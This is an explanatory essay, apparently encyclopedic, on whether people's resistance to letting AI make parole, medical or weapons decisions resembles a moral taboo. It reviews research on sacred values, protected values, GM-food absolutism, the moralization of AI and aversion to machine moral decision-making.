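# Taboo and Moral Aversion in Resistance to Giving AI Authority

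## What it means to defer to an AI, and what makes an objection a taboo

Many people object to letting artificial intelligence make certain decisions, such as who leaves prison, who gets a donated organ or whom a weapon kills. Some object even if they assume the machine would decide well. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this objection resembles a taboo or is an ordinary complaint about how machines reach decisions and what they lack, such as understanding or someone to hold responsible. A taboo is a shared prohibition that people feel is wrong to break, or even to consider breaking, regardless of the effects. Researchers also disagree about whether the objection is any guide to how much authority AI should have.

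A parole board makes a good test case. Its members decide which prisoners may leave prison early, and part of what they have to judge is a matter of fact: will this person commit another crime? Suppose someone offers the board an AI system that predicts reoffending better than the members do, and suppose the evidence for this is sound. The board could give the system any of four levels of authority:

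- The AI informs. It estimates each prisoner's risk, and the members weigh the estimate along with the file, the hearing and whatever else they think relevant.
- The AI recommends. It proposes release or refusal, and the members then decide.
- The AI decides subject to human veto. Its decision takes effect unless the members step in to reverse it.
- The AI decides finally. No member can reverse it.

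A human can have the last word both when an AI recommends a decision and when it makes one that humans can veto. The two arrangements differ when the humans do nothing, because the recommendation lapses but the decision takes effect.

Louisiana has moved through much of this range in a few years, with a fairly crude tool. Its corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER, a computerized risk score, to work out what classes or counselling a prisoner needed. As ProPublica reported with Verite News in 2025, officials began to use the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and a 2024 law made a low score a requirement for a hearing. When Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021 with a moderate score, one member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to free him. Three years later the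 state cancelled the hearing of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same score and a similar record. The score is now final only if it is moderate or high. A low score gets the prisoner a hearing, where, according to ProPublica's later reporting, a single no vote is now enough to refuse parole.

Louisiana's law is a poor test of how people feel about machines, though, because people may dislike it for many other reasons. The score is based mostly on facts about the prisoner's past that cannot change, it ignores efforts at rehabilitation, and critics expect it to harm Black prisoners most. The imagined board removes as many of these complaints as possible to see whether an objection remains, but it can't remove all of them. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the Louisiana board, told ProPublica that he looked at a prisoner's disciplinary record and courses, and at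 whether the warden or the victims supported release. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much those things should count.

### Deference, advice and tools

Deferring to an AI means acting on its judgment because it is the AI's judgment, instead of forming one's own. A parole board member who considers an AI's risk estimate along with what the prisoner told her, and then makes up her mind, is taking advice. If she votes for release simply because the AI recommended it, she is deferring. If she has software pull up the prisoner's disciplinary record, she is using a tool, because only she makes a judgment about release.

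Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the name "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. There is a serious argument for this view, based on track records. Suppose the system is right about 80 prisoners in 100 and the member about 65, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 41 prisoners, and the system will be right about 28 of those and the member about 13. Unless she can tell which 13 those are, she makes the worse bet each time she overrules the system.

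Lange nonetheless rejects preemptionism, partly because AI systems can be opaque and tend not to show the hesitation or doubt that warns us about a human expert. Lange instead treats the output as one reason among the user's others. The user should defer unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not consider. A member who learns that a prisoner has just lost his sight, for example, meets the fourth condition. This view allows a good deal of deference, and the four conditions are perhaps best read as ways of finding the 13 cases.

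How much a person defers does not depend only on the system's formal authority. Before the 2024 law, TIGER was officially one factor among many, but some Louisiana board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. That looks a lot like deference to a system that was only supposed to inform them. A member who can veto the system's decision and works through every case herself isn't deferring at all. If the AI's decision is final, the members have nothing left to defer on, and the legislators have deferred on everyone's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay that sets out several arguments for AI deference before rejecting them, describes the change as one in "who is doing the deciding".

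People can also defer without choosing to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could get AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to it made them less willing to admit ignorance even though they were rewarded for accuracy, so sensible reliance on a good source can't explain the effect. The results of *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, are harder to classify. AI recommendations with reasons swayed people about as much as human social pressure did, while recommendations without reasons had less effect. That suggests people were weighing the arguments, as they would with advice. But in interviews, many of those who had seen the reasons mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, which sounds more like deference.

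### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

The psychology of taboo comes mostly from research on things people refuse to sell. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, so its members refuse to compare it with ordinary things, such as money or convenience, or trade it for them. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. A routine trade-off, such as buying a house, involves nothing sacred. A tragic trade-off is a choice between sacred things, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children who need it.

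Unlike a merely difficult trade-off, a taboo one seems wrong even to think about. A parent who works out a price for a child has failed as a parent, whatever the figure. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question itself offensive and confusing.

Tetlock and colleagues tested this with a story about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another, he had one liver and had to choose between two boys. Some of the 228 participants read that he decided quickly and easily, and others that he took a long time. Although careful deliberation normally reflects well on a decision maker, participants were more outraged when he took a long time to choose between a life and money (an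 average of 4.48 on a seven-point scale) than when he decided quickly (3.23). When he had to choose between two lives, a quick decision caused more outrage (4.37) than a slow one (3.18).

People also seem to want to cleanse themselves morally after considering a taboo trade-off. In another experiment, student political activists judged a list of deals that included the sale of organs, votes and adoption rights. Tetlock and colleagues asked how willing the students were to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals, willingness averaged 5.68 out of 7 when the request came after the list and 4.35 when it came before. Conservatives showed a similar gap. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, but acknowledge that the list may just have made the threat look more real. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of the deals, so what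 counts as sacred depends on the community.

Handing parole to a machine can fit this pattern. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote Louisiana's bill, said he wanted to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively". To anyone who thinks a prisoner is owed a hearing before human beings, that is a nearly pure taboo trade-off, because the state gives up the hearing to gain efficiency. The imagined board has a weightier reason, since better predictions could mean fewer victims, and described that way the trade-off is tragic. The description matters a great deal. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone recasts it as routine or tragic.

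In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) approached the same refusals through protected values, which resist trade-offs, particularly with economic goods. They traced this resistance to rules about what one may do rather than concern for the results. In an example from later work, someone with a protected value for forests thinks it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if another buyer would take the shares and refusing would not protect any trees. Similarly, a member of the parole board with such a value would refuse to sign a machine's decision even if a colleague were ready to sign in her place.

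### The marks of a taboo

This research suggests four things to look for in someone who objects to the parole system.

People show consequence insensitivity when they say they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, measured it by offering the answer "This is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits." In the case of parole, an objection is consequence-insensitive if the objector would still refuse a system that prevented many crimes and kept fewer harmless people locked up. Someone who demands very high accuracy is not giving the taboo answer, because they would accept the system if it were accurate enough.

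Quantity insensitivity is the view that one breach is as wrong as many, so a single case decided by a machine would be as bad as a thousand. The evidence for this mark is more mixed. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, but Baron and Leshner found that fewer people treated their values as absolute when the harm was smaller or less likely. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found only a weak tendency to disregard the number of separate acts, which is the closer parallel to parole cases.

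Universalism is the belief that an action is wrong for everyone everywhere, including people who see nothing wrong with it. Lim and Baron gave the same questionnaire to students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and asked whether people have an obligation to try to stop an action even if they don't think they do. A universalist who opposes letting an AI decide parole would still object if a neighbouring state gave up its human parole board, even if her own state kept one.

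The last mark of a taboo is outrage that someone even considered the proposal. People are angry at an official who spent a month studying it before turning it down, much as they were angry at Robert for thinking too long.

None of these signs alone proves that an objection is a taboo. Someone with a carefully reasoned principle against torture will also call it wrong everywhere and whatever the benefits, so consequence insensitivity and universalism show only that a person holds an objection as absolute. Outrage at merely considering the idea is stronger evidence of a taboo. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on this research, describes a test that also provides stronger evidence, which is to ask people for their reasons, change the proposal to meet those reasons, and see whether they still refuse.

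People are also less absolute about their values than they claim. Baron and Leshner asked people to try to think of a benefit great enough to justify each action they had ruled out. The share of values that people called absolute then fell from 48 to 34 percent, but barely changed for values that nobody had challenged. A taboo can also look like an ordinary objection. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tend to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade-off is necessary. A board member who can't bear the thought of a machine deciding parole may therefore insist that human judges predict better.

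People who object to an AI's risk score may be objecting to its use of group statistics rather than to the machine. Tetlock and colleagues describe "forbidden base rates", statistical generalizations that people refuse on moral grounds to apply to individuals, such as crime rates by race. A risk score also generalizes from groups, and a human clerk could apply the same score using a printed table. To show a taboo specific to AI, a study would have to find that people object more when a machine applies the score than when a clerk does.

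### Sacrilege with and without God

"Sacrilege" in the strict sense is an offence against God or holy things, but a sacred value need not be religious. Tetlock and colleagues count the social democrat's belief in racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy as sacred values, along with the fundamentalist's faith.

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, give evidence that the secular kind of violation is real even when people use religious words for it. They asked 365 Americans how far various practices, including the use of drones that fire missiles autonomously, amounted to playing God and how acceptable they were. The more people saw the use of these drones as playing God, the less acceptable they found it, though the correlation was modest (−0.25), and neither religiosity nor belief in God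 accounted for the link. The concept fits AI authority awkwardly, because playing God means that humans take too much power for themselves, whereas the parole board would be giving power away. On Waytz and Young's scale, agreeing that a non-human authority should govern some domains even counts as a sign of the aversion, though they presumably meant God rather than software.

### Two separate questions

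Surveys and experiments can answer whether resistance to AI authority works like a taboo, but whether the feeling is a reliable guide to how much authority AI should have is a philosophical question. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) separates the two questions in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* She first described evidence that a minority of people moralize AI, meaning that they turn a practical question about it into one of right and wrong, and in a second essay she asks whether it is reasonable to do so.

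Whether an objection is a taboo doesn't determine whether it is right. Tetlock and colleagues' list of taboo deals includes selling votes, and a person who recoils from that without being able to say why is still right that it would harm elections. An objection that isn't a taboo can also be mistaken. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a survey in which Germans guessed that human experts get 20 to 30 percent of predictions about loan default or reoffending wrong, but demanded an error rate below 10 percent from machines. Their objection wasn't a taboo, because they would accept a machine with a low enough error rate, but they probably underestimated how often human experts are wrong.

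## The view that people treat ceding decisions to AI as a violation

The case for a taboo rests on people who, unlike the Germans who wanted an error rate below 10 percent, won't name any figure they would accept. Psychologists found many such people among opponents of genetically modified food, and have since found them among opponents of AI. The strongest argument the evidence supports is that these people say no benefit would change their minds, object to uses of AI that have few risks in common, and avoid AI even when doing so leaves them worse off. Someone who thought it wrong to touch a product would do all of this, while someone weighing up its faults would be unlikely to.

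### The precedent of genetically modified food

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, set out to explain why Americans hold firm views about genetically modified food while knowing little about it. Only 37 percent of the American public thought the food was safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of the members of a large scientific association. Yet in another survey, 54 percent of Americans said they knew very little or nothing at all about biotechnology. People would need to know the risks and benefits to weigh them, so this pattern makes more sense if they are applying a rule against tampering with food, which requires no knowledge of how the tampering works.

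To find out, Scott and colleagues adapted four statements from Baron and Spranca's work on protected values. They surveyed 859 people who matched the US population in age, gender and income, and asked whether they agreed with each statement about the genetic engineering of plants and animals. In paraphrase, the statements were:

- I don't oppose it.
- The law should forbid it, however large the benefits and however small the risks.
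- Allowing a little of it is just as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where nobody saw anything wrong with it.

All but the first of these marks correspond to consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. Scott and colleagues called people absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and wanted it forbidden whatever the benefits. They excluded 56 people who contradicted themselves by wanting a ban on something they didn't oppose. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64 percent) were opponents, and 366 of those (71 percent) were absolutists, which is nearly half of everyone who gave a consistent answer. The marks also tended to occur together, with 80 percent of participants either agreeing with all three taboo statements or disagreeing with all three.

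The pattern also appears in France and Germany. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States, France, and Germany*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 93 percent of French opponents and 87 percent of German opponents objected to the food regardless of the consequences.

Scott and colleagues linked this absolutism to disgust. Participants imagined people consuming modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Once the analysis controlled for disgust, anger did not distinguish absolutists from other opponents. The role of disgust is disputed. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) defend their earlier finding that the link between a disgust-prone temperament and opposition to modified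 food disappears when researchers measure that temperament properly.

As a check, Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins. This comparison may be more useful for understanding reactions to AI, because AI isn't food. Seventy-two percent of people gave absolutist answers, and this time anger, not disgust, set them apart from the milder opponents. So absolute opposition doesn't require disgust, and AI could provoke it without seeming unclean.

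An absolutist answer reveals little about a person's reasons, as the dolphin example also shows. People who would ban fishing that kills dolphins, whatever its benefits, presumably object to the deaths, which are an ordinary harm. Similarly, someone who would never let a machine decide parole could be thinking of the prisoners it would wrongly keep in prison. In the food survey, perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions far better than disgust did (a standardized coefficient of 0.55 against 0.12). In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) dismissed people's claims to be indifferent to consequences as "empty absolutism".

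Scott and colleagues tested once whether arguments could sway the absolutists. In a pilot study with 355 online workers, some people read ten arguments for genetic modification before answering the four questions, including arguments that it could prevent blindness and hunger among the world's poor. Among those who read the arguments first, 29 percent were absolutists, compared with 35 percent of those who answered the questions first. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, or it could be a real shift that the pilot was too small to confirm. Baron and Leshner had seen a larger drop, but their participants were searching for exceptions to their own values rather than reading the other side's arguments. In the pilot, opponents of the food rated even the best arguments as unpersuasive.

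### The same questions about AI

Inbar also helped apply the method to AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that some people's opposition to AI resembles a taboo. The preprint began with two studies in 2025 and now includes four.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first used 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024 to compare the moral language around AI with the language around vaccines and genetically modified organisms, which have both attracted moral opposition for decades. Headline writers moralized AI to a comparable degree. Their moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Much of it therefore seems to be a response to AI that people could use.

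The surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks than headlines, which are evidence about journalists, and American journalists may be unusual. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a cautionary bias in the North American ones.

In three surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 percent, depending on the use. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, and most also showed quantity insensitivity and universalism. In an earlier version of the preprint, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered, which were art, companionship and legal AI, the closest of the three to the parole board.

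Opponents were a minority of respondents for every use, and absolutists were a smaller minority. If just over half of the opponents of each use were absolutists, absolutists would make up about 3 percent of the public for the least opposed use and 22 percent for the most opposed. Even if every opponent were an absolutist, the highest figure would be 44 percent, slightly below the 46 percent that Scott and colleagues found for genetically modified food. So the public may moralize AI less than modified food, even if headlines moralize AI just as much. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the preprint who thinks this kind of moralization is a problem, similarly wrote that the moralizers are a minority "despite how loud they are" when he introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's second essay.

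The three marks that most opponents showed don't include outrage at the mere proposal, which is stronger evidence of a taboo. The surveys therefore provide better support for the claim that many opponents consider their objection absolute than for the claim that it is a taboo.

#### One attitude or several?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also asked whether people have separate views about each use of AI or one underlying attitude to all of them. Researchers call such an attitude a latent factor. They can't observe it directly, so they infer it from answers that rise and fall together. A teacher might similarly infer that pupils have some general ability if those who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in French and history. The study used structural equation modelling, which makes this inference more exact. Researchers propose several arrangements of hidden causes, work out the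 correlations each would produce, and see which arrangement best fits people's actual answers.

A single factor fitted best, meaning that someone who strongly moralized AI art was also likely to moralize legal AI and AI companions. This is surprising if people judge each use by its own risks, because the risks have little in common. AI art might take work from illustrators, a legal tool might invent a precedent, and a companion might make a lonely person lonelier. Someone who weighed these risks separately could easily oppose the legal tool and enjoy the art. The result is much less surprising if people think there is something wrong with AI itself.

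The shared attitude may not be moral in origin. A general belief that AI is unreliable, or that the companies selling it are dishonest, would also make people's answers rise and fall together. The single factor shows that the attitude is general, but the evidence that it is moral has to come from the absolutist answers. Correlations between answers that people gave at the same time also can't establish what came first, though the earlier version of the preprint takes the single factor as support for the idea that the moral attitude comes first and shapes people's later views about AI's effects.

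The same difficulty affects the finding that moralizers typically justified their opposition in practical terms. Someone might agree that the law should forbid legal AI however small the risks, then complain that it makes mistakes. The complaint may be a respectable excuse for a feeling the person can't explain, much like the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca found. Or the person may really be worried about mistakes, and have chosen the most emphatic answer available to say so. To tell which is right, researchers would have to ask whether people would still object if the AI made no mistakes.

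#### What moralizers do

The last study measured people's behavior. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants from two of the surveys back after 75 and 573 days and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them, according to another version of the preprint. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with 42 percent less AI use. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average participant and someone who moralizes AI more than five out of six others do. If the average participant used AI ten times, this person would use it about six times.

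This is the most impressive result in the preprint, for two reasons. First, these people passed up a benefit that was actually on offer, which is harder than telling a survey that no benefit would change your mind. Second, AI systems improved a great deal in the 573 days between the survey and the task, so an attitude that simply tracked their performance ought to have changed too.

Still, moralizers used AI less, which is different from refusing to use it. A strict taboo would have shown up as a group of people who never used it, whereas the 42 percent figure describes a slope across all participants. The study also didn't experimentally vary how much participants moralized AI. People who moralize AI might also have less practice with it or trust its grades less, and either could account for some of the difference.

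### Playing God

Studies of opposition to "playing God" are the closest that secular research has come to examining sacrilege. Waytz and Young asked whether some people are more averse to playing God than others, and whether this affects their behavior. They wrote a scale of seven statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some mention God, such as "playing God is morally wrong" and the statement that God is better placed than humans to decide matters of life and death. Others don't, such as the statement that some matters are beyond human influence. One expresses the opposite view, that humans should be free to intervene in everything. People's answers to the seven statements were very consistent with one another despite these differences.

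People with high aversion scores were less willing to fund science. When 304 Americans divided money among government agencies, those with higher scores gave less to the National Science Foundation but more to the Department of Defense and the federal prisons, so they weren't simply hostile to everything the government does. In another study, people had 30 cents to keep or give away, and those with high scores gave less to stem cell research.

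A third donation study resembles a test for taboo. Waytz and Young offered 306 people two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which develops "golden rice", a crop genetically modified to supply the vitamin. They told participants that golden rice was the better solution and had the backing of Nobel laureates. The more averse people were to playing God, the less they favoured the golden rice charity. But the link was weak (−0.13), and it was no longer statistically significant when Waytz and Young controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

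Waytz and Young never tested whether the scale predicts attitudes to AI. They wrote in 2019 that they expected the aversion to influence opposition to robotics and AI, but their closest evidence was the study of autonomous drones, in which people rated the drones themselves instead of completing the scale. The correlation for drones was −0.25, much weaker than those for genetically modified organisms (−0.45) and childhood vaccines (−0.43), which suggests that concern about playing God matters less to people's views of machines that choose their own targets than to their views of vaccines.

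Two of the other experiments are relevant to the parole board, and neither gives the taboo view much support. In one, people compared established practices with new ones. They saw a new medical procedure for manipulating cells as slightly more like playing God and slightly less acceptable than the old one, even though it reduced the old one's risks. But they saw a new way of sentencing drug offenders as no more like playing God than the old way, and found it more acceptable (4.96 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale). People apparently welcome reform in criminal justice. However, Waytz and Young chose sentencing because human authority over it is clear, and an AI that sentenced people would take that authority away.

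In the other experiment, people wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God. Their examples included giving birth, running a small business and deciding which garden insects to kill. They then rated a list of scientific practices as somewhat more acceptable than did people who had written about cooking a meal (about 4.05 against 3.82). Waytz and Young suggest that the exercise made playing God seem less novel. If so, aversion to AI authority might also fade with familiarity. That is compatible with the 573-day result, since everyone could become more relaxed about AI while those who had moralized it most remained the most reluctant.

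Waytz and Young conclude that people dislike human agency in a domain they think belongs to another agent, whether God, fate or nature. By analogy, people might dislike machine agency in a domain they think belongs to humans. On this account, people who think parole decisions belong to humans would see an AI making those decisions as a violation, however well it predicted reoffending. Studies would have to test this analogy directly to provide evidence for it.

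### Feeling too special to score

Parole boards judge a person's character, among other things. Purcell and Bonnefon (2022), in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, asked how people would feel about an AI that did this for everyone, using their online and offline behaviour to score traits such as loyalty, integrity and racism. In a representative sample of 446 people in the UK, 40 percent thought it unacceptable for AI to measure moral traits and 26 percent thought it acceptable. Opinion was more evenly divided on personality traits that have little to do with morality, such as leadership (34 percent unacceptable, 30 percent acceptable), and more hostile on mental health (49 percent unacceptable, 23 percent acceptable).

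For each of the 17 traits, people who thought AI would measure it well were more likely to find the measurement acceptable. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, which is strong for a survey of this kind. The findings described so far could be explained by people guarding something sacred, but these correlations don't fit that explanation well. Someone who thought moral scoring was wrong in itself would have no reason to find it more acceptable when they expected it to be accurate.

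Purcell and Bonnefon then looked for the source of people's doubts about accuracy. They sorted participants into 16 moral profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They knew how common each profile was from 131,015 people's earlier answers to the same questions. Participants saw their own profile and a chart of 16 unlabelled bars showing how common the profiles were, then guessed which bar was theirs. In the first of these studies, 88 percent chose a bar that was too low, and very few thought their profile was among the most common. The error persisted in a second study that paid people for correct answers.

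Some of this would happen even if everyone guessed at random, because most people have common profiles, while a random guess is as likely to land on a rare profile as a common one. The chart therefore somewhat exaggerates people's vanity. In the final study, which made the connection with AI, the 506 participants tended to think that AI would be less accurate for people with unusual morals. The more firmly they believed this, the worse they expected AI to do with their own morals.

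People who believe they are exceptional complicate the case for a taboo. Such a person can admit that an improved AI judges most people correctly and still reject its judgment of her. Purcell and Bonnefon warn that resistance may outlast improvements in the technology for this reason. She looks like an absolutist because published accuracy figures don't change her mind, but her objection is about accuracy, and she would accept a score she believed described her accurately. Stubborn resistance is therefore weaker evidence of a taboo than it seems, unless researchers also find out whether people believe the improvement applies to them.

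A prisoner facing the parole board is the person being scored. Calvin Alexander had gone nearly blind when Louisiana cancelled his hearing, and he had good reason to think that a score based on his past had missed something. The Louisiana system did ignore such things, so the belief that a machine overlooks what is distinctive about a person isn't always a bias. Board members and voters, however, are judging a system that will score somebody else. Purcell and Bonnefon's explanation, that people object because they see themselves as unique, applies less to them. If they object just as strongly, there must be another reason.

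### Opposition to using AI and opposition to AI authority

Almost all of this research concerns uses of AI or another technology, and reveals little about how much authority AI should have. An AI that makes pictures decides nothing on anyone's behalf. A chatbot usually informs or recommends. "Legal AI" could mean anything from software that searches old cases to a machine that passes sentence. An AI moral score is only information until an employer or a parole board acts on it. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) also covers uses, with 587 Americans judging 100 applications.

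Of the technologies Waytz and Young compared, autonomous drones come closest to AI with final authority because they fire missiles without a human operator. But the comparison was with vaccines and modified crops, not with drones under human control, so it can't show whether people objected to a machine making the decision or to the killing.

The grading task has a similar limit, because people were choosing how to do their own work. Grading does involve judgment, so those who avoided AI may have been refusing to defer to it. But someone can refuse an AI's help with grading and have no strong view about whether a school should let AI mark its exams.

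The single latent factor is among the better evidence for a moral attitude to AI, but it fits poorly with a taboo on AI *authority*. If one attitude covers art, companions and legal tools, it probably extends to parole as well, and many people who object to an AI parole board will object to AI in general. But an attitude that applies equally to a picture and a prison sentence can't be a response to handing over decisions, because the picture involves no such handover.

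Religious practice offers a clearer example of people objecting specifically to AI having authority. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) describes an AI "priest" that appeared on Catholic.com in 2024. After a public backlash, the site removed its clerical title within two days but kept the chatbot, which suggests that much of the offence came from presenting it as a priest. For Catholics, a priest has an authority that a layman lacks, however good the layman's answers are.

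A comparable test for parole would keep the AI, the prisoners and the accuracy the same, and change only whether the AI informs, recommends, decides subject to veto or makes the final decision. If people's sense of violation is about ceding decisions, it should be weak when the AI only informs the board and grow sharply as the board gives up control. None of these studies varied the AI's level of authority this way, so they can't distinguish people who would accept the board consulting an AI but never obeying one from people who object to any use of AI.

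## The view that people object to what machines lack and how they decide

A simpler explanation is that people hold machines to the standards they apply to one another. They want whoever decides on a prisoner's release to understand what is at stake, care about it, and respect moral rules even when breaking them would give better results. They doubt that a machine does any of this. If this fully explains the resistance, people should also object to a human who decides the way they think machines do, and they should accept a machine in jobs where its shortcomings don't matter. Experiments partly support both predictions, which would not follow from a taboo on machines.

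### Whether the decision maker has a mind

This view builds on nine studies of people in the United States and Canada that Bigman and Gray (2018) reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They started from research on mind perception, the degree to which people believe something can think and feel. People tend to see machines as having some ability to think and almost none to feel, so Bigman and Gray expected people to consider machines unfit to make moral decisions.

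In one of the studies, half of the 240 participants read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The other half read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for CompNet or the committee to make parole decisions. The committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The gap was almost as large for life-and-death decisions in a car, where a human driver averaged 4.33 and a computer program 2.80.

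Participants in the parole study also rated how well CompNet or the committee could think (plan ahead, for example) and feel (experience guilt or compassion). CompNet scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability these perceptions accounted for. They multiplied how much less mind people saw in the machine by how much acceptability rose with perceived mind among people judging the same decision maker. For parole, thinking accounted for about half of the gap and feeling for about a tenth, which left two fifths unexplained.

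The proportions varied widely between studies. When the decision was whether to fire a missile from a drone, feeling accounted for about two thirds of the gap and thinking for about a sixth. The variation may be because the decisions call for different qualities, but there is also a statistical problem. Nearly everyone gave the machines the lowest possible score for feeling, so it is hard to separate the effect of lacking feelings from the effect of being a machine. Bigman and Gray also told all participants in the parole study that the emotional testimony of victims was important, which made feeling sound like part of the job.

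Another study avoided these problems by leaving machines out. Bigman and Gray asked 485 people about Colonel Jones, a human officer who had to decide on a drone strike, and varied how well he could think and feel. People found it less acceptable for him to decide when he was a poor thinker (2.71 against 3.27) and when he had little capacity for emotion (2.76 against 3.24). This is probably the best evidence for the view, because a taboo on machines can't explain objections to a human officer. If the two effects add up, they come to about one point. In an earlier version of the story, the gap between the colonel and a computer was 1.63 points. Lacking the ability to think and feel could therefore explain most of the gap, and perhaps more than these figures suggest, since even an unemotional colonel presumably seems to feel more than a computer.

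### When the machine decides well

Bigman and Gray tested whether people object to machines only because they expect them to make worse decisions, by telling participants how the decision turned out. In one story, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. When Jason died, people rated HealthComp as less acceptable than the doctor (1.91 against 2.81). In a separate study he recovered fully, and people still rated HealthComp as less acceptable (2.71 against 3.43). In the drone story, the gap between the computer and the colonel was not significantly smaller when the missile killed the terrorist than when it missed him and killed four children.

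Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion doesn't depend on bad or unknown outcomes. A taboo would also persist when the outcome is good, because someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide whether a child has surgery will think so whether or not the child recovers. The finding rules out one ordinary objection, that the machine got this case wrong, but the machine's lack of a mind and a taboo remain equally plausible explanations for the aversion.

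Objections to a successful strike could still reflect worries about accuracy. People who think a computer is unreliable can consider it reckless to use one even when an operation succeeds, just as driving drunk is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. To rule this out, the story would have to include the computer's success rate. Average acceptability across the colonel and the computer was also higher when the strike succeeded (3.08) than when it failed (2.37). Under a strict prohibition on machine decisions, success would not make the computer more acceptable, but Bigman and Gray found no clear sign that it gained less from success than the colonel did.

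### Advice, feeling and expertise

Bigman and Gray next tried to reduce the aversion in three ways. They first let the machine give advice. Of 100 people who read about Jason, only 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted Dr. Jones to decide alone, and 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Both explanations allow for most people accepting a machine's advice while almost nobody wants it to decide. The 32 who turned down the advice are harder to explain, because a doctor with a normal human mind would still have made the decision. They may have felt that a machine had no place there at all, or they may have doubted its advice, since the story gave no evidence that it was useful.

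Presenting the machine as able to feel did not clearly make it more acceptable. Participants heard HealthComp speak either in a flat computer voice, describing itself as devoid of emotion, or in an expressive voice, describing itself as able to feel. The difference in acceptability (2.29 against 2.43) was small enough to be chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people object to machines' lack of feeling, because participants mostly didn't believe the machine. Their ratings of its capacity to feel rose only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional voice also unnerved people, which would have cancelled out any benefit.

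Expertise had the largest effect, at least when people could compare the two candidates directly. When HealthComp and Dr. Jones both had success rates of 75 percent, 7 percent of people chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent, 72 percent chose HealthComp, though more than a quarter still chose the doctor. Most of those who turned down an equally good machine would apparently have accepted a better one, as the Germans in the survey of error rates would have. A defender of the taboo view could reply that choosing the doctor now meant harm to more patients, so the choice resembled a tragic trade-off. Tetlock had found that people often give way once someone describes a taboo trade-off as a tragic one.

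In another version, each person read about either HealthComp or Dr. Jones and was told that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. A success rate of 95 percent did not improve people's ratings of HealthComp. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome, and note that people rated an average doctor slightly higher than an expert machine, though the difference fell just short of significance. However, a high success rate did not detectably improve ratings of Dr. Jones either. People seem to have trouble using a percentage when they are judging only one decision-maker, whether human or machine, so their indifference to it is poor evidence of a special attitude to machines.

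### Objecting to how machines decide

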